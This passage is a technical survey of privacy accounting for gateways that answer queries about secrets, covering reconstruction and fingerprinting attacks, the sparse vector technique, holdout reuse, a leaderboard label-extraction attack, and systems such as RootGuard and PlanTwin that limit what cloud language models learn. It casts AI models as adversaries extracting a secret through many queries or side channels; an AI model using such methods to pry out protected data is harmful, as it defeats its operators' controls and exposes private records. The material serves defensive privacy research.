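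The leakage then adds linearly. By the chain rule, the total is the sum of what each query and each reply reveal given the history. The queries reveal nothing, because the adversary bases them on the history alone. For every possible history, the gateway has set the noise to limit the next reply to b nats under the correct belief, so the average over histories is also at most b. After T queries,

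I(S; R₁, …, R_T) ≤ bT.

As with Rényi and concentrated differential privacy, a square root appears only when the budget is converted to a more familiar guarantee. The guessing inequality implies that the adversary's advantage, p − q, is at most √(bT/2), so a hundred times as many queries raise this limit only tenfold.

The secret must stay the same across all queries. Battiston and colleagues built a fast PAC-private extension for the database system DuckDB that uses 64 random half-samples of the data. It redraws the samples for each query so that it can apply a separate budget to each. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that redrawing the sample doesn't protect against an adversary who wants to know whether a record was ever used. After ten independent half-samples, 99.9 per cent of records have been used at least once, so even without seeing a reply, the adversary can be almost certain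 that any given record was used.

### A million queries to an image classifier

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The secret was which half of the 50,000 training images the system had used. They made 128 possible halves, with each image in exactly 64 of them, and chose one half as the secret. They then trained a model on each half. For every query, the gateway ran all 128 models, added noise to the prediction of the model trained on the secret half, and released the label with the highest score.

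At a budget of 2^−32 nats per query, the released labels were correct for 87.79 per cent of test images. Without noise the figure was 95.80 per cent, and a model trained on all the images reached 97.37 per cent.

The limit on membership guessing, meaning guessing whether a particular image was in the secret half, follows from the total budget. After a million queries, the total is

10⁶ × 2^−32 ≈ 0.000233 nats.

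The adversary starts at even odds, so q = ½. Writing p = ½ + a, the left-hand side of the guessing inequality is approximately 2a² when a is small. Therefore

a ≤ √(0.000233/2) ≈ 0.0108,

and the adversary is right at most 51.08 per cent of the time. After 10,000 queries the limit is 50.11 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues compare the million-query result to differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10^−5, which gives about the same limit on membership guessing. The two guarantees are equivalent only for this attack. Differential privacy limits how far the adversary's odds can change for any prior, while the PAC guarantee holds for a random choice among these 128 halves.

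Accuracy hardly depends on the budget once the budget is small. It was 87.90 per cent at 2^−16 nats per query, a budget 65,536 times larger than 2^−32. When all 128 models agree, the variance is zero, so the gateway adds no noise. If even one model disagrees, a budget of 2^−32 requires noise with a standard deviation in the thousands, while the scores are only 0 or 1. The system is therefore accurate mainly on images whose label does not depend on which half it used.

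A payroll gateway would have the same limitation. If asked whether the last digit of the payment code is odd, it would add noise with a standard deviation of about 23,000 to an answer of 0 or 1. It would give clear answers to questions about bugs that do not depend on the payment code.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own system, using the best possible rule for inferring membership from the replies. At 2^−32 nats per query, the attack did no better than chance, even after a million queries. At 2^−12, it was right 74 per cent of the time after 100,000 queries and practically always after 600,000. But the attack queried randomly chosen training images instead of looking for the most revealing ones. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) tested four differentially private prediction systems and measured much less leakage when the adversary could not control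 the queries. An attack with more revealing queries might therefore do better, though it could not exceed the theorem's limit.

### What the theorem requires

The gateway needs the correct prior to set the noise. If it is set up for a million equally likely codes, but the model has seen an old email that narrows them down to two, the gateway will add too little noise from the first query. Xiao and Devadas show how to account for such extra information by conditioning both the mutual information and the starting chance on it, but the gateway can do this only if it can identify what information the model has. Overestimating the model's knowledge of the distribution is less of a problem, because a bound that holds for an adversary that knows the true distribution also holds for one that does not.

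The set of possible secrets must be small enough for the gateway to evaluate every query on every candidate and update each candidate's probability. This is feasible for a million payment codes if the queries are simple, but there are far too many possible payroll tables to list. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from a sample in such cases and leave the details to future work. Their restriction to 128 halves made exact tracking possible, but an adversary that knows the list has a 1 in 128 chance of guessing the entire training set before it sends a query.

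Finally, the model must have no side channel to the secret, meaning that its next query may depend on the secret only through the recorded history. If the model found part of the code in a backup file, its queries could depend on it, and the gateway's copy of the model's beliefs would be wrong. The noise would then protect against an adversary with less information than the real one.

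## How many accurate answers a budget can buy

Better accounting lets a gateway give more answers for the same budget, but there is a limit. If the model gets enough answers and they are accurate enough, it can calculate the secret from them, so no one can prove that such answers are private. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, trace this limit to a 2003 paper by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, whose attack led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

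### The reconstruction attack

Suppose the payroll table records whether a court has ordered deductions from each employee's wages. The model has the rest of the table. It may query the number of people in a group who have such an order, and the gateway adds noise to each count.

A case with four employees, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, is small enough to work by hand. The gateway adds or subtracts one half at random, so every answer leaves two possible counts. The model asks three questions:

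1. How many of the four have an order? The answer is 3.5, so the true count is 3 or 4, and at most one person has no order.
2. How many of Ben and Cara have one? The answer is 0.5, so the count is 0 or 1, and at least one of them has no order. Given the first answer, exactly one of them has none, and Ana and Dev both have orders.
3. How many of Cara and Dev have one? The answer is again 0.5, so at least one of them has no order. Dev has one, so Cara does not, and Ben does.

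The three answers together determine the status of all four people, although no single answer determines anyone's. The model would have needed more questions if the coin tosses had been less lucky.

The simplest general version of the attack asks about every possible group drawn from n employees. Suppose every answer is within E of the true count. The model then picks any list of guesses whose counts are also within E of every answer. This list can be wrong about at most 4E people. If it were wrong about more, it would either miss the orders of more than 2E people or invent orders for more than 2E people. Either way, one of the questions covered exactly those people, and their true and guessed counts would differ by more than 2E, so no answer could be within E of both. For 1,000 employees and errors of up to 50, the model gets at least 800 people right.

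That version needs 2^1000 questions. Dinur and Nissim's practical version uses questions about random groups and needs only a number proportional to n, but the noise must be well below √n. If a list of guesses is wrong about m people, its count for a random group typically differs from the true count by at least about √m/2. Noise much smaller than this cannot hide the difference over many questions, so the number of people the attack gets wrong is at most proportional to the square of the noise. Linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of inequalities, finds a suitable list quickly.

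For 1,000 employees, √n is about 32. To answer 1,000 counting questions with a total budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10^−6, the concentrated rule requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 86. Both numbers grow in proportion to √n when there are n questions, so better accounting could reduce the noise by a constant factor but could not change how fast it grows.

Blocking reconstruction is a weaker goal than privacy. For example, a gateway could answer every question from a random half of the table and double the result. No attack could then do better than guessing about the people in the other half, but the gateway would not protect anybody in the half it used.

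The commercial database system Diffix tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise by adding some for each condition in a query. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* explains that a query listing the members of a random group needs so many conditions that the noise reaches about √n, enough to stop the attack. An attacker therefore needs short queries that select random-looking groups. Researchers nevertheless succeeded against several versions of Diffix. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which motivated it to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 census data.

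### Fingerprinting

A different kind of attack, using about n² questions, works despite far more noise. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has many independent yes-or-no attributes, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The gateway publishes the average of each attribute with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, equivalent to 100 people in a headcount.

The model has Maria's attributes and tests whether she is in the table. It multiplies each published average by her value for that attribute and adds up the results. If she is in the table, her own record contributes 1/1,000 to every product, so her expected score after d attributes is d/1,000. Otherwise it is zero. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.2√d. After 10,000 attributes, her expected score is 10, only half the standard deviation of 20. After a million, it is 1,000, five times the standard deviation of 200, and the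 model can determine almost with certainty whether she is in the table. For a table of n people, the number of attributes needed grows with n² because the signal is proportional to d/n and the noise to √d.

A gateway could defeat this attack by answering "about half" every time, without consulting the table. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proves a limit that applies to every possible gateway. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to protect films and software. The publisher hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Customers who pool their copies to make a pirated one can mix the patterns, but wherever all their copies have the same mark, the pirated copy must have it too. A tracing procedure can then use the pirated copy to identify at least one of those customers.

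Bun and colleagues turn each customer's pattern into a database record, with one column per mark. If every record has a 1 in some column, any estimate of that column's average that is accurate to within 1/3 rounds to 1. The rounded estimates therefore behave like a pirated copy, and the tracing procedure can name someone in the database. This is incompatible with differential privacy, which requires that removing that person's record barely change the probability that the procedure names them. With the record removed, the procedure would almost never name them, because it almost never names anyone who was not involved.

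The best codes, due to Gábor Tardos, need roughly n² columns for n customers. A differentially private estimate of d averages therefore needs at least about √d records, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if it is accurate only to within 1/3. Without privacy, a number of records proportional to log d is enough to estimate the averages in the wider population. For d = 1,000,000, the private estimate needs something like 1,000 records, while log d is about 14.

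Bun and colleagues extend the bound to larger sets of counting queries. For some sets of K queries about records with d yes-or-no attributes, a private mechanism that answers each to within α needs at least about √d · log K/(α²ε) records.

### The price of adaptivity

Statisticians met a related problem when they reused a sample to answer questions about a larger population. If they fix their questions in advance, simple averages over n records remain accurate for a number of questions exponential in n. But questions chosen in response to earlier answers can pick out chance patterns in the sample that don't hold in the population. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives the error of simple averages after k adaptive questions as proportional to √(k/n), so the averages become useless when k reaches about n. If the answers had unlimited precision, two questions could be enough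 to make them useless, because the digits of the first answer could encode the whole dataset.

Differentially private noise extends the limit to about n² questions for a table of n people, because it prevents the answers from depending much on any one record. For example, if a table has 1,000 people and the noise has a standard deviation of 100, or 10 per cent of the table, a budget of ε = 2 allows 1,351 counts. A table of 100,000 people can have noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 for the same relative error. The same budget then allows about 13.5 million counts, or 10,000 times as many for a table 100 times as large.

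Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient mechanism, private or not, can stay accurate beyond about n³ adaptive questions. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Their attack recovers the sample one record at a time. In each round, the adversary asks about n² questions based on a fingerprinting code and uses the answers to trace one record. It then leaves that record out of later questions, so the next round exposes a different one. Encryption hides how each question treats people outside the sample, because the mechanism might otherwise get information about the population from the questions. Once the adversary has nearly all the records, it can ask what fraction of the population is among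 them. The answer computed from the sample is close to one, while the true fraction is close to zero.

In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) reduced the number of questions needed from about n³ to about n². They compare their method to a television company that finds pirated episodes online while a series is still running. When the company traces a pirate, it cancels that subscription and continues with the next episode. The method traces all n pirates in a single sequence of questions, whereas Hardt and Ullman started a new code for each one.

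The same attack applies to privacy. Steinke and Ullman show that any efficient mechanism that accurately answers around n² adaptive questions can be made to reveal nearly all its records, so it can't guarantee even minimal privacy. Differential privacy is achievable when the number of questions is just below this threshold. These are worst-case results, which allow an adversary that knows the population's distribution and asks artificial, encrypted questions about records with many attributes.

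The n² limit still stands for efficient mechanisms. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, add that a mechanism without random noise fails much sooner, after about n questions, if the adversary has unlimited computing power. How many records a given accuracy requires is less clear. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) gives the known minimum for k questions at error α as roughly

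min(√k, √log|U|)/α + 1/α²,

where |U| is the number of possible records. It describes as a central question whether any mechanism needs so few.

### The sparse vector technique

A gateway can handle far more questions if most of the answers are unsurprising. Suppose the model asks, after every change to the payroll script, how many employees would be paid a different amount. The answer is usually few or none, and the model only needs to know whether the number is above 200.

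The sparse vector technique suits this pattern because "below" replies do not add to its fixed privacy loss. Wang's *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection* reproduces a version from Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook. This version adds Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the secret threshold and fresh Laplace noise with scale 4/ε to each count, and it ends the session at the first "above" reply.

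The whole session is ε-differentially private. Removing Maria's record from the table changes each count by at most one. If the noisy threshold is one higher for the table without her record, every question answered "below" for the real table is answered "below" for this one too. Shifting the threshold's noise by one changes its probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Keeping the final answer "above" then requires a shift of at most two in that question's noise, which contributes another factor of at most e^(ε/2).

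More questions require a wider margin around the threshold, because at least one is more likely to draw unusually large noise. At ε = 1, a margin of 49 covers the noise on all 10,000 counts with 95 per cent probability. A million counts require a margin of 67 for the same probability.

To continue after an "above" reply, the gateway draws a new noisy threshold and uses more of the budget. According to *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020), the table needs roughly √c · log m records to allow c "above" replies among m questions.

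This technique is easy to get wrong. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, showed that versions whose designers believed neither reply used any of the budget do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Raising the threshold accounts for all the "below" replies at once, but it makes every "above" less likely, so each "above" needs its own share of the budget. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, concluded that most variants in the literature were not private.

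### Private multiplicative weights

The sparse vector technique reveals only whether a number is large. *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis* (Hardt and Rothblum, 2010) introduced private multiplicative weights, which gives numerical answers and still uses the budget mainly when its prediction of an answer is far off.

The gateway keeps a guess at the distribution of records in the table. At first, every possible record has equal weight. For each question, the gateway computes an answer from the guess and compares it with a noisy version of the true answer. If the two are close, it releases the answer computed from the guess, which uses almost none of the budget. If they are far apart, it releases the noisy answer and corrects the guess.

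For example, the guess may put 50 per cent of employees in sales when the noisy answer is 30 per cent. The gateway multiplies the weight of every possible record in sales by 0.9 and of every other record by 1.1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The guess now puts 45 per cent in sales. This correction also improves the guess's answers to related questions, such as how many people in sales joined last year.

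The number of corrections is limited. Hardt and Rothblum measure the distance between the guess and the real table by relative entropy, which starts at no more than ln N, where N is the number of possible records. Every correction reduces it by at least about 1/n, and it cannot fall below zero. After roughly n corrections, ignoring logarithmic factors, the guess must answer every further question well. The error after k questions is proportional to

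log(1/δ) · (log N)^(1/4) · log k / (ε√n).

The number of records needed to answer k questions accurately grows only with the logarithm of k, even when the questions are adaptive. Bun and colleagues' lower bound shows that, for large sets of questions, no private mechanism can answer them accurately with substantially fewer records.

This is consistent with the n² limit, which applies to mechanisms whose running time stays manageable as the number of attributes grows. Private multiplicative weights has to process every possible record for each question. That is easy with 20 yes-or-no attributes, which give about a million possible records, but not with 60, which give about 10^18.

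### Continual counting

Another way to answer many questions with less of the budget is to exploit their overlap. Suppose the model monitors failed salary payments and receives an updated total every day. Each failure affects every later total. Under basic composition, separate Laplace noise on each of 1,024 totals would need a standard deviation of about 1,450/ε.

The binary tree mechanism adds noise to blocks of days instead. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) describes a tree in which each leaf is a single day and each higher node holds the total for the days below it. The total after day 13 is the sum of three blocks: days 1 to 8, days 9 to 12, and day 13. For 1,024 days, each failure falls in 11 blocks, and each total combines at most 10 blocks. Adding Laplace noise with scale 11/ε to every block makes the whole series ε-differentially private,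 and the standard deviation of a total is at most 49/ε. For 2^20 days (about a million), this maximum rises only to 133/ε.

The largest error over T days grows in proportion to log²T/ε, and for over a decade nobody knew whether a better method existed. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) proves that none does when δ = 0, apart from constant factors. For δ above zero, Gaussian noise reduces the growth in T to log^(3/2) T. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) credits Bairaktari and Larsen with the breakthrough that showed this rate to be unavoidable too. *An Exposition of GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on DP Continual Counting* (2026) presents an AI model's proof of a bound that covers both cases:

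error ≥ c · (log(Tε)/ε) · min{log(Tε), log(ε/δ)},

where c is a constant. At δ = 0 the second logarithm is infinite, and the bound becomes log²(Tε)/ε.

#### Privacy that expires gradually

If a company resets a model's privacy budget every month but keeps using old data, the worst-case privacy loss is multiplied by the number of resets. A monthly budget of ε = 2 could become 24 over a year. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) notes that some real systems reset their budgets periodically, including Apple's first large deployment of differential privacy.

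Andersson and colleagues propose that protection should instead weaken gradually, at a rate known in advance. The privacy loss for an item that is d steps old may be at most ε · g(d), where g never decreases. The simplest method adds fresh noise of the same size to every total. An item that has affected d totals then has a loss of dε, which reaches 365ε after a year of daily reports.

A variation on the binary tree does much better. At each step, the gateway adds the noise of all the blocks that contain the current day. This gives g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2, and the largest error is proportional to log T/ε, which is lower than is possible with constant protection. At ε = 0.1, an item's privacy loss is at most 0.2 on the first day and about 1.9 after a year. This weakening protection suits information such as login times, which often become less sensitive, but not the payment code, which remains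 just as sensitive until the company changes it.

### The reusable holdout

In machine learning, a hidden test set, or holdout, is a secret kept from a learner. Developers train a model on other examples, then use the holdout to estimate how well the model will work on new data. If they keep adjusting the model in response to its holdout scores, it may come to fit chance patterns in the holdout, and the scores will then be too high.

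*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, a gateway for this situation. The learner has full access to the training set but can reach the holdout only through Thresholdout. A query is a function that gives each example a value from 0 to 1, such as 1 if a classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not. The learner wants to know the function's average over the population.

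Thresholdout starts with a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B:

1. It adds Laplace noise with scale 2σ to T and keeps the result secret.
2. For each query, it calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout, and takes the difference between them.
3. It adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 4σ to the noisy threshold and compares the difference with the result.
4. If the difference is not above this level, it returns the training average, which the learner could have calculated itself. The learner finds out only that the two averages are close.
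5. If the difference is above it, the query has overfitted to the training set. Thresholdout returns the holdout average with Laplace noise of scale σ, deducts 1 from B and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

This is the sparse vector technique with a noisy number after each "above". For a holdout of n examples, the whole interaction is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn) and δ = 0. For example, ε is 1 when n = 10,000, σ = 0.01 and B = 50. The number of questions the learner can ask is exponential in n, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n².

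The proof's constants are too large for practical use. Suppose the learner asks 1,000 questions, 10 of which may reveal overfitting, and every answer should be within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent probability. The theorem then requires a holdout of about 17 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in their proof are not meant to be used directly.

One experiment tested a version with less noise on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50 per cent of the time on new data. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier.

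With an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was over 63 per cent, although the classifier is useless on new examples. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the selection by luck, and their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 0.015. Their sum favours the correct label by 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6 (using the unrounded correlation), with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22, so the classifier is right about 63 per cent of the time on the holdout.

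Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. Its reported accuracy could still be off by up to 0.04, because it returned the training average whenever it was within that distance of the holdout average. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, enough for an accuracy of up to about 61 per cent. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

### Leaderboards and the Ladder

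Machine learning competitions face the same problem on a larger scale. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, scores submissions on part of a hidden test set and shows the results on a public leaderboard. It uses the rest of the test set for the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public scores that requires no machine learning. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. With 4,000 hidden labels, 1,000 random submissions raise the public score to about 61 per cent, while the true accuracy remains 50 per cent. The gap grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels.

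Their alternative, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. The Ladder adds no noise and protects the labels by limiting what it reveals. With a margin of 0.05, 1,000 submissions can produce at most 2^358 different sequences of responses, so the responses carry at most 358 bits in total. Exact scores on 4,000 labels could carry 12 bits each, or 12,000 bits over the same 1,000 submissions.

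After k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This is consistent with Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues' result about mechanisms without noise, because the Ladder tracks only the best score so far and does not estimate every submission's accuracy. The guarantee is loose, allowing an error of about 0.23 for 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions. In simulations of the majority attack, the error was no larger than the best of k random submissions would produce by luck. Each improvement makes the next one harder to achieve by chance, so only about log k of the k random submissions receive a new score.

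Blum and Hardt also recalculated the leaderboards of a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method, with only a few swaps in the top ten. Kaggle's method had caused little overfitting. They suggest that participants who use the test set only to check whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary competitors, but it comes from one competition and is of little use for predicting what a participant could learn by deliberately trying to extract the labels.

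Such a participant could also open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one person controls M accounts, the number of test examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Each account has its own allowance, so the protection weakens, as it does when copies of a model have separate quotas. Blum and Hardt describe a more conservative version that keeps one Ladder for each leaderboard rank and runs every submission through them in order, so it does not matter who submitted it.

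## Systems that budget what a cloud language model sees

Most of the methods so far assume that the model queries a table for numbers, but in practice people send cloud language models lab results, project files and passages from documents. Lahjouji and Colaco find that the least protected risks in such systems are compositional leakage, in which harmless pieces add up to something sensitive, and inference across sessions. They argue that the foundations of data privacy suit stored data and one-time releases, and need rethinking for agents that work in many steps. This is only partly true of differential privacy, since its composition theorems cover long interactions. But those theorems need a known privacy loss for every release, and a paragraph of text has no known privacy loss.

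They recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection. It attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where labelled data may go. A label can show that a reply depends on the payment code, but not how many of the code's twenty bits the reply reveals. Three systems from 2026 try to limit how much is revealed. They can't be ranked on a common scale, because they use different units and Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy.

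### RootGuard: adding noise once

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents RootGuard, which protects numbers. A patient's software agent sends medical measurements to an online diagnostic service. For example, the service may calculate the FIB-4 score, which estimates liver scarring from age, platelet count and two liver enzymes, and interpret it using rules the patient does not know. The agent is the gateway, and the service is the adversary. The service can request any measurement repeatedly or make the agent calculate any function of the measurements, and it knows exactly how the agent adds noise.

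The usual defence adds fresh noise to every number the agent sends. Requesting the same measurement repeatedly and averaging the answers defeats this, much as the majority vote exposed the last digit of the payment code. The error of the average falls as 1/√q after q readings, so sixteen readings cut it to a quarter of the error in a single reading.

Values derived from a private number give the service more information about that number. Suppose the agent sends a noisy height and then a body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) with its own noise. A service that has the weight can use the BMI to calculate a second estimate of the height. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how steeply BMI changes with height. For a person who weighs 100 kg and is 1.6 m tall, one centimetre of height changes the BMI by about 0.5. If heights in the population span 50 cm and BMIs span 30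 points, both changes are roughly 2 per cent of their ranges, so the noisy BMI reveals about as much about the height as another noisy height would.

Some formulas reveal far more about their input. Suppose x lies between 1 and 100, and x and its reciprocal 1/x are each released with noise equal to 2 per cent of their range. When x goes from 1 to 2, it moves by about 1 per cent of its range, which the noise hides, but 1/x falls from 1 to 0.5, about half its range. At x = 1, where the reciprocal is steepest, it is 100 times as revealing as x. This is the worst case, since the reciprocal reveals almost nothing near x = 100. In general, if L is this amplification factor, releasing x and the derived value separately at the same ε can cause a combined privacy loss of up to (1 + L) times that of releasing x alone.

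RootGuard avoids both problems by drawing the noise for each private number once, before the conversation starts. It stores the noisy copies and calculates everything else from them. When the BMI is requested, RootGuard calculates it from the noisy height and weight, and a repeated request gets the same reply. Both replies are post-processing of the stored copies, so they reveal nothing beyond those copies. For names and identifiers, RootGuard uses format-preserving encryption. It would turn the payment code into another six-digit number, which the model could pass from one program to the next without any indication of whether the real code begins with a zero.

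Anshumaan and colleagues tested this on eight medical formulas, using data on 200 men per formula from a US health survey. Their simulated adversary calculates the most likely true value from all the readings it has. According to the paper's introduction, the adversary's error against fresh noise is 21.8 per cent after one query and 6.2 per cent after 16. In the detailed results, however, the error falls from 16.5 to 5.9 per cent when the adversary concentrates on one value, and the average error falls from 10.2 to 3.2 per cent when it spreads its queries over all values. With stored copies, the error does not change with the number of queries.

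### What RootGuard's extra accuracy costs

The paper also describes a "double asymmetry". Extra turns are supposed to make RootGuard more accurate without reducing privacy, while with fresh noise they reduce privacy without improving accuracy. In the accuracy experiment, at ε = 0.1 per turn, fresh noise produced an error of 20 to 22 per cent in the final medical score, however long the conversation lasted. RootGuard's error was 13.6 per cent when the adversary made one query per private number, 7.8 per cent with two and 5.6 per cent with three. At two queries, RootGuard put patients in the wrong risk category 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for fresh noise.

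The accuracy improves because the experiment sets the total budget to ε times the number of turns, and RootGuard uses all of it for the stored copies. FIB-4 uses four numbers, so an equal split gives each a budget of 0.125 in a five-turn conversation and 0.325 in a thirteen-turn one. A larger budget means less noise, so each copy reveals more. The reconstruction experiment, however, kept the noise on each value fixed while the number of queries grew. No single setting therefore has both the rising accuracy and the constant privacy.

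The next table shows how the adversary's average reconstruction error over all values depends on the noise. It assumes an equal split for the stored copies.

| ε per value | One stored copy | Fresh noise, 16 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If the budget had grown with the number of turns here too, 16 queries and a final turn at ε = 0.1 would have given each value a budget of about 0.65 on average. The adversary's error against the stored copies would then have been between 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, lower than the 3.2 per cent it reached against fresh noise.

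A service could not trigger this improvement during a conversation. RootGuard draws its noise before the first turn, so it has to fix the budget then, and forcing more turns later doesn't change the stored copies. To get a more accurate score, the user has to decide in advance to reveal more.

The baseline is also weaker than it needs to be. With fresh noise, the experiment calculates the score from the latest noisy copy of each number and ignores the earlier ones. A service with three copies of each could average them, which would reduce its error from 20.3 per cent to roughly 12 to 14 per cent. RootGuard with an equal split reaches 11.4 per cent at that point. The rest of its advantage comes from dividing the budget unequally. If the score changes at rate hᵢ with number i, whose range has width Dᵢ, the error is smallest when

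εᵢ ∝ √(hᵢDᵢ).

A number with four times the influence therefore gets twice the budget. RootGuard calculates the rates at public population averages, so the split reveals nothing about the patient. The anaemia formula, one of the eight, lists the red-cell count as an input but does not use it in the final score, so that count gets only the minimum budget.

This weighting leaves the value with the largest share of the budget less protected at first. After a single query, the adversary's error on that value was 15.1 per cent against RootGuard and 16.5 per cent against fresh noise. RootGuard protected it better only after the adversary had asked several times.

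The ε in these experiments also means something different from the ε in earlier sections. RootGuard uses metric differential privacy, in which the permitted likelihood ratio grows with the distance between two values. It divides each range into 1,000 points and allows a ratio of e^(εd) for values d steps apart. At ε = 0.1, this guarantee hides a patient's exact haemoglobin reading but not the rough level. One step is 0.013 g/dL, so readings of 13.0 and 14.3 are 100 steps apart, and the allowed ratio is e^10, or about 22,000.

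As printed, the paper's main theorem adds nothing to this, because the adversary's advantage cannot exceed 1 and the theorem's upper bound is a sum of terms of the form e^(εd), each at least 1. The proof contains a tighter version, e^(εd) − 1, which at ε = 0.1 is informative for values up to six steps apart. The post-processing argument does not depend on this theorem and remains valid.

Releasing a noisy copy of each number once and reusing it has practical drawbacks too. If the noise pushes a patient's score over a risk threshold, every later answer repeats the mistake. The agent must also keep the same copies across sessions, because adding new noise each time would make the averaging attack possible again. And someone has to identify every private number beforehand, which the paper assumes is done perfectly.

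In a final test, the language model GPT-5.4 nano ran the patient's side for 21,600 sessions. It held the true values and called the noise tools as instructed, and the score errors were close to the simulated ones (7.6 per cent for RootGuard and 22.2 per cent for fresh noise, at two queries per number). In real use, the privacy protection would depend on that model never sending a true value directly. Anshumaan and colleagues do not cover agents that decide for themselves what to disclose.

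### PlanTwin: a map of the files instead of the files

Adding noise works for measurements but makes no sense for source code. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that a model can often plan work without reading the material. For instance, to plan a security comparison of a login module and a payment module, it needs to know that both exist and which operations are available.

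PlanTwin gives the cloud model an abstract map of the files. A local program works out what each file is for, removes names and secrets, replaces exact values with coarse categories, and puts the result into a fixed form. A requirements document, for example, becomes "artifact 17", a recent, restricted, medium-sized document that contains tables and dates and is useful for comparisons. Lines on the map show which files depend on which. The cloud model replies with a plan of permitted operations, such as a security audit of artifact 17. A local gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real files and sanitises the result before sending it back.

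Yu and colleagues assume that the cloud follows the protocol but tries to infer as much as it can, perhaps using public code repositories and common project templates. It may try to identify a particular file, recognise the same file in two sessions, or deduce the kind of project.

The researchers tested PlanTwin with four cloud models on 60 made-up tasks. They scored each plan by the overlap between the operations the model chose and those the task called for, where 1 is perfect. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.808 with PlanTwin's map and 0.843 with the raw files. The best small model running entirely on the user's machine scored 0.567. With PlanTwin, none of the passwords, keys or names planted in the files reached the cloud. Software that finds and deletes sensitive patterns in the text gave better plans, at 0.887, but missed 16.5 per cent of the sensitive items overall and 88 per cent of those in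 the coding tasks. When the researchers switched off PlanTwin's redaction step, the planted items still did not reach the cloud, because the fixed form has no place for free text.

The combination of attributes in a map entry can still reveal which file it describes. In a separate test, a simulated adversary had to match a map entry to one of 15 candidate files. It chose correctly 33.5 per cent of the time when it had only the file's type, 78.6 per cent when it also had the file's role, and 94.1 per cent when it had all the attributes tested. Random guessing would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

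PlanTwin's answer to this problem is a budget for every file. Each new attribute has a cost in points:

| Attribute | Cost |
|---|---|
| Type of file | 0.5 |
| Role, such as "authentication module" | 2.0 |
| Each tag describing the contents | 1.0 |
| Each tag describing possible uses | 0.5 |
| Each link to another file | 3.0 |
| Age category | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity category | 1.0 |

Showing the same attribute again uses no additional points. The requirements document above, with three content tags and two use tags, would use 8 points without any links. Its entry also includes a size category and a confidence score of 0.86, but the list of point values includes neither.

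#### Fifty-eight tasks on one budget

To see what happens when budgets run out, Yu and colleagues ran 58 of the tasks in a row without resetting them. By the end, the budgets in all ten subject areas were used up. Average plan quality was 0.767, only slightly lower than the 0.773 for the same tasks with a new budget each time.

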